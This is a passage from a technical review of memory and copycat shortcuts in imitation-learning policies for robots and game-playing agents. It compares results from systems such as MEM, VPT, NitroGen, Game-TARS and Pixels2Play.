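3. The policy trains on both tasks at once, with the loss $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{questions}}$.

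The same attention layers retrieve information for both answers and actions, so learning to find the bread when answering a question should also help the robot find it when acting. HALO also restricts attention to the $k$ entries in memory that best match the current situation, which keeps most of the robot's accumulated errors out of each decision.

On tasks of up to eight minutes, the questions raised the success rate by 7 percentage points and the restriction on attention raised it by 9. The full system succeeded in 41% of trials, compared with 18% for policies that relied only on what the vision-language model classified as relevant. Imitation must therefore have taught the network to retrieve information that the questions did not cover.

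This seems to conflict with the password experiment of Sobol Mark and colleagues, in which training a network to predict the number of buttons pressed made it type much worse. Both methods train the network to report facts about the past, using answers taken from demonstrations, so the operators' steady timing could be a shortcut for HALO too. HALO's questions may avoid this because they cover locations and the order of events as well as counts, and no single shortcut answers them all, but this is a guess. The higher success rate does not itself show that the policy relied less on spurious correlations, since a second training task can improve a network's features in other ways.

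### What memory costs on tasks that do not need it

In the robomimic tests of *Gated Memory Policy*, a diffusion policy with 120 steps of history did significantly worse than one with 16 steps or none. Past-token prediction did not prevent the drop. The gated policy stayed competitive with the memoryless one by keeping its memory gate closed.

Other designs kept their memory in use without an obvious loss in performance. *VPWEM* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent observations in full and trains a separate network to compress older ones into a fixed number of summary vectors. It matched its baselines on robomimic and beat them by more than 20% on MIKASA's memory tasks. SimpleMemVLA averaged 97.5% on LIBERO, a general benchmark where several policies without long memory score about 97%. These scores are so close to the maximum that a small loss could go unnoticed.

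MEM offers the most direct comparison, because Torne and colleagues tested $\pi_{0.6}$ with and without memory on tasks that need only the current image, such as folding shirts and building boxes. The two versions did about equally well, which the researchers attribute to pretraining data that included robot demonstrations of varying quality and speed, rollouts of earlier policies, human corrections and internet video. In such a mixture, a shortcut that predicts one operator's next action is likely to fail for another operator.

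One experiment supports part of this explanation. Researchers added the video encoder to a $\pi_{0.6}$ model only in the final training for each task, after the model had already trained on diverse robot data without memory. This version was noticeably worse at using the past than one that had memory throughout pretraining, but better than the version that averaged past frames, so the encoder's design helped too. To use memory well, a network apparently has to train with it on varied data.

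The experiment varied the stage at which the model received its memory but not the diversity of the data, so it can't show that diversity is what protects MEM from copying. A direct test would pretrain the same model, with memory, on a large but uniform set of demonstrations.

### Using the memory of a failed attempt

Remembering its own mistakes often harms a robot's performance, but those mistakes can also be the most useful thing in its memory. Physical Intelligence, the company behind MEM, describes a robot trying to pick up a flat chopstick. Without memory, it misses and then repeats the same movement, whereas with memory it changes its approach after the first miss. In another test, the robot has to open a refrigerator without a clear sign of which side opens, and only the policy with memory tries the other side after failing.

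Torne and colleagues deliberately trained this behaviour. For the chopstick, they let the policy fail, then a person took over and demonstrated a better grasp. For the refrigerator, the operators did not know at first which way the door opened, so their recordings contained wrong attempts followed by right ones. During training, the policy kept the failed attempt in memory and learned to imitate the correction. A memoryless version trained on the same corrections improved much less because it could not tell which strategy it had already tried.

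The gated policy learned something similar from repeated trials. In each episode it had six attempts to push a cube of unknown friction into a target area, and the episode counted as a success only if the last three attempts all worked. On the fourth attempt in one episode, the policy attended mainly to the second, which had pushed the cube too far, and the third, which had not pushed it far enough. It then chose a speed that brought the cube to rest inside the target.

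Both policies trained on histories in which a failure came before a better action. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such histories, and BPP's keyframes or MEM's notes may drop the failed attempts. That keeps the robot's history similar to the demonstrations, but a robot that remembers only its successes cannot tell that it has already pulled on the wrong side of the door. MEM avoids this trade-off by keeping the failure in its recent video and leaving it out of the long-term note.

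## Games: short memory, long memory and the effect of scale

Torne and colleagues left open whether varied training data protects a policy from copying. That question is much easier to test in video games, because people have already recorded vast amounts of play and a policy's mistakes cause no physical damage. Games also differ in how much memory they require. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) sort the modes of the shooting game Counter-Strike by this requirement. Target practice needs only quick reactions. "Deathmatch" also requires players to find their way around a map and keep track of ammunition, and the full competitive game adds strategy and teamwork.

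### A shooter with a few seconds of memory

Pearce and Zhu's policy learned first from about 70 hours of strangers' play and then from three hours of play by one strong player. A program recorded the strangers by joining their online games as a spectator. The policy received 16 images per second and no record of its own key presses.

The first version stacked the most recent frames. This worked for target practice, but in deathmatch the agent often got stuck in doors or corners and lost track of enemies mid-fight. A recurrent layer seemed to fix both problems. Against the game's medium-difficulty bots, the finished agent made 1.25 kills per death, compared with 4.33 for a strong human player.

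The agent's memory was still short, because the recurrent layer trained on sequences of at most four seconds. The agent would search one area, go through a door into a second, pause, and then go back to search the first, repeating this several times. Pearce and Zhu blame the short sequences for this. The agent also sometimes took cover behind a wall during a fight and then walked off in the opposite direction. A second recurrent layer gives the network more ways to process the past without lengthening the training sequences. Adding one lowered the ratio of kills to deaths in all six comparisons, though some of the differences were small.

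The agent normally pressed the most likely movement keys, which can leave a policy stuck indefinitely, like the robot at the drawer handle. After three seconds without movement, the program sampled from the predicted probabilities instead. Pearce and Zhu had also removed periods of immobility from the spectator recordings.

### Players who do nothing

Idle moments caused more trouble in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on some 70,000 hours of online videos of the game. The videos do not show which keys the players pressed, so a separate network, trained on about 2,000 hours of labelled play, inferred each action from the frames before and after it. The policy received 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds at 20 frames per second, and could also use stored features from earlier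 in the same video. It did not receive past actions.

People did nothing in 35% of frames, while early versions of Baker and colleagues' policy often did nothing in more than 95%. After they removed idle frames from the training data, the policy crafted more items. Removing only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than removing all idle frames.

At least some of this idleness arose because one version of the policy decided on each key separately, though it looks like inertia and could also come from copying a few seconds of history. Suppose that players in some situation either walk forward or attack, each half of the time, and never do both or neither. A policy that decides on the two keys independently presses neither in a quarter of cases. The version with separate keys often did nothing even though its training data contained no idle frames.

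*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) had the same surplus of idle play in its recordings. It kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half of the time, which discarded 45% of the recordings. Its final policy receives a single frame, so it has no past frames to copy from. A single screen can still show that a player is idle, for instance when a menu is open, so too much waiting is not in itself evidence that a policy misuses its memory.

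Magne and colleagues' recordings contained a more blatant shortcut. The videos came from players who display a picture of their controller on the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers took the action labels from this picture, but blanked it out for the policy, which might otherwise have learned to read the buttons instead of the game, much like the network that relied on the dashboard light.

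Deleting idle frames has a price, since waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game-playing model from ByteDance, raises this objection. In its data, more than 90% of actions repeat the one before. Its training keeps all these steps but gives the repeats less weight. If the player has held an action for $k$ steps, including the present one, the weight of that step in the loss is

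$$\omega = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The total weight of a run stays below 2, however long the player holds an action. In the traffic-light recording, the two runs of 250 steps would have a combined weight of about 4. The one switch that a copying policy gets wrong would make up a quarter of that total instead of one part in 500. The table shows the effect on the game model, in per cent.

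| Measure | Ordinary loss | Less weight on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all recorded steps | 59 | 47 |
| Correct predictions where the action changed | 12 | 39 |
| Success in rollouts, exploring and handling objects | 44.9 | 46.2 |
| Success in rollouts, combat | 14.5 | 22.2 |
| Success in rollouts, menus and crafting | 37.8 | 42.3 |

The weighting made the model play better, although it predicted players' actions less accurately overall. The model trained with the ordinary loss did not always repeat the last action. If the test recordings had as many repeats as the training data, a model that did so would have been right more than 90% of the time, not 59%. The gain in exploration is small enough that it could be due to chance.

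### One frame for a thousand games

NitroGen learned from 40,000 hours of play across more than 1,000 games. It receives one image and produces a chunk of 16 actions. Magne and colleagues also tried longer inputs, including frames spaced further apart. They found no benefit from using more than one past frame, but they give no figures for this comparison.

They suggest that the opening situation in these action games already shows the policy what to do. However, they chose their 30 test tasks so that this would be true, so memory could help little. The explanation is also incomplete, because an opening image can show that the task is to reach a certain door but not which rooms the agent has searched since. The attempts typically last a few minutes, long enough for an agent to search the same room twice, as the Counter-Strike agent did.

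Other explanations fit just as well. Many games display what a robot would have to remember, such as the player's health or the number of keys collected. The action chunks already keep short movements consistent. An extra frame shows how things are moving but also reveals the player's last action, and the benefit and harm might cancel out. A modest effect could also go unnoticed, because the main test used only 150 attempts, five at each of the 30 tasks. With a success rate near 50%, chance alone shifts the average by about four percentage points.

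Separate results for tasks that need memory would help decide between these explanations. Magne and colleagues describe NitroGen as a fast-reacting model that cannot plan far ahead, so their finding is about quick action games, not games in general.

### Memory that lasts for minutes

Game-TARS keeps far more of the past. Its context holds recent images, actions and written reasoning in full. For older steps, it keeps only the reasoning, which the model writes at selected moments. This reasoning covers more than 2,000 steps, or roughly two to three minutes of play.

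*Game-TARS* does not compare different memory lengths. Its closest test is an experiment that removed the written reasoning, which would leave nothing to store in the long-term memory. In Minecraft, the model succeeded in 55% of trials without reasoning, 63% when it reasoned at selected moments and 45% when it reasoned at every step. With constant reasoning, the model sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already reached a goal and stopped, so storing a false conclusion can be worse than storing nothing. Reasoning also helps the model choose its next move, so memory may explain little of the eight-point gain from selective reasoning.

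The model also needs its history to infer the player's mouse sensitivity, as well as to recall events. This setting determines how far a given mouse movement turns the view, but the screen doesn't show it, so the model has to work it out from how far the view turned after its earlier movements. To teach this, the researchers multiplied all the mouse movements in each training segment by a random factor. They left the first few actions out of the loss because the model cannot yet know the factor at that point.

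The effect of a past movement on the view is real evidence about the setting, but the training data also offer an easier cue. The same factor scales every movement in a segment, so a model can infer it from the size of the player's earlier movements alone. In a rollout, those earlier movements are the model's own guesses, so a model that relied on their size would stick to the scale of its first guess. The published experiments do not show which cue the model uses.

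### The brake light in miniature

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested whether more data and larger networks make a policy less dependent on such cues. They began with a tiny version of the dashboard example. A network is given whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether the brake was on at the previous step, and three irrelevant random numbers, and it must predict whether the driver brakes. The driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle, but obstacles stay for several steps, so the brake's previous state predicts braking almost as well.

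The two cues disagree in two situations, and the researchers measured what the network does in each:

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on}).$$

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second has $c = 2.2$. A perfect network has infinite $c$, and one that relies mainly on the light has negative $c$.

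Every network with non-linear layers came close to the right rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress. It could represent the rule by putting all its weight on the obstacle, so the problem was training, not capacity. If it trained on the usual log-probability loss, it should have found the rule eventually, because that loss has no false minima for a linear network. The experiment is best read as showing how quickly training moves a network off a shortcut.

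It is also a favourable case, because the demonstrations show both situations in which the cues disagree, one when an obstacle appears and the other just after it has gone. The driver never makes a mistake, and nothing is hidden from the network. This is what Spencer and colleagues call the easy regime, where enough data removes the problem.

### Scaling up to 1.2 billion parameters

The main experiment used recordings of people playing more than 40 games. The policy, called Pixels2Play, receives the last 200 frames (ten seconds of play) and the player's true actions at every earlier frame. Yue and colleagues included the past actions because the policy then held keys down for several frames at a time, as people do. But having past actions as input also makes the copycat shortcut directly available to the policy. They saw pronounced causal confusion when they had little data, and also when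 the main network, rather than a small separate decoder, predicted key presses.

They trained networks of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on five amounts of data, from 30 million to 500 million frames (roughly 420 to 7,000 hours). They then measured how much each policy relied on the images:

1. Take a recorded sequence of frames $o$ and actions $a$.
2. Replace some frames at random with frames from another scene in the same game, giving $\tilde o$, and leave the actions as they were.
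3. Compare the policy's predicted probabilities $f$ before and after the change, at several points in the sequence.

$$\text{score} = \sum \text{KL}\big(f(o, a),\, f(\tilde o, a)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A policy that only copied the recorded actions would score zero. The score generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except at the smallest amount of data.

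A high score shows that the predictions depend on the images, but not that they depend on the right things in the images. A policy would also score well if it read a dashboard light, or if it inferred the last action from past frames and repeated it. Larger networks may also make more confident predictions, which could by itself raise the score.

A network's score also kept rising after it had started to overfit. This makes sense if the network was memorising recordings and reproducing the action that went with a familiar frame. The continued rise also makes the effect of data harder to interpret, because Yue and colleagues compared the networks when each had its lowest test loss, and more data usually delays overfitting. The networks with more data may therefore have scored higher partly because they had trained for longer. At some points in training, the 600-million-parameter network scored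 higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million.

The researchers tested each network with rollouts, running it three times in two simple games of their own, a hovercraft race and a shooter. The shooter score is hits on enemies minus hits received.

| Parameters | Layers | Hovercraft lap (seconds, lower is better) | Shooter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
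| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

The 600-million-parameter network has fewer layers than the smallest one, so depth and size do not rise together. Lap times follow depth closely, with the two deep networks five to seven seconds faster than the two shallow ones. The shooter score follows size more closely. Four networks are too few to establish either pattern, but they show why the scaled experiment can't confirm the toy result about depth. In the full commercial games, the researchers judged the play themselves, without knowing which network they were watching, and preferred that of the largest network.

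All these rollouts used networks trained on the full dataset. The claim that more data reduces copying therefore rests on the score from recordings and the researchers' observations during development.

### More of the same, or more variety?

In Codevilla and colleagues' driving tests, more data had the opposite effect, and inertia grew with the hours of training data. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the driving study counted cars that stayed stopped in a new town, while the game study measured predictions on recordings that resembled the training data. The smallest game dataset was also about four times as long as the largest driving dataset, and the exception in the game study occurred with that smallest dataset.

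The difference most plausibly comes from a lack of variety in the added driving, as Codevilla and colleagues suggest. The game recordings, by contrast, came from many players with different habits and equipment. If copying fails on one frame in 500, ten times as much driving contains ten times as many of these informative frames, but their share stays the same. If the new frames show the same few junctions, a network may learn what those junctions look like instead of learning about traffic lights.

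Yue and colleagues did not separate variety from volume either. Their smaller datasets were fractions of the same collection, and test loss fell slowly as the fraction grew. For the largest network, with $D$ the number of training frames, it followed

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.234}.$$

Halving the second term, the part that more data can remove, takes about 19 times as much data.

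More data should weaken a shortcut when they include more situations where the shortcut and the true cause would lead to different actions. Recordings of many players help, as do recordings that show a mistake and its correction. Yue and colleagues collected some of these corrections by letting a policy play until it got stuck and then having a person take over. These corrections were less than 1% of their labelled data. More demonstrations also helped the robots that had to remember a mug or a block's starting place.

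More data should not help when the player knows something that the policy does not receive as input. In the five-armed bandit, a larger dataset and a larger network would only make the policy copy more closely the informed expert's habit of pulling the same arm again after it fails. More hours of skilled play also should not help in states that no recording shows.

Depth should help most when the shortcut is easy to compute and the true cause is hard to compute. In Pixels2Play, the policy receives the previous action as an input, which a shallow network can copy, while finding an enemy in an image takes many layers. A policy that receives only images must infer the previous action from them before it can copy it, so extra layers could make it better at copying as well as at interpreting the images.

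Larger networks can also learn more of what is peculiar to their training data. Baker and colleagues compared three sizes of their Minecraft policy. Right after training on online videos, the smallest, with 71 million parameters, crafted the most in rollouts, but the largest, with 500 million, had the lowest loss on held-out videos. After further training on recordings of people building houses in the version of the game used for testing, the order reversed and the largest did best. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had at first been too sensitive to the look of online videos.

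A cleaner experiment would hold the number of frames fixed and draw them from one game, ten games or forty. If variety is what weakens the shortcut, the policies trained on more games should get stuck less often in rollouts, even though each has seen less of any one game.
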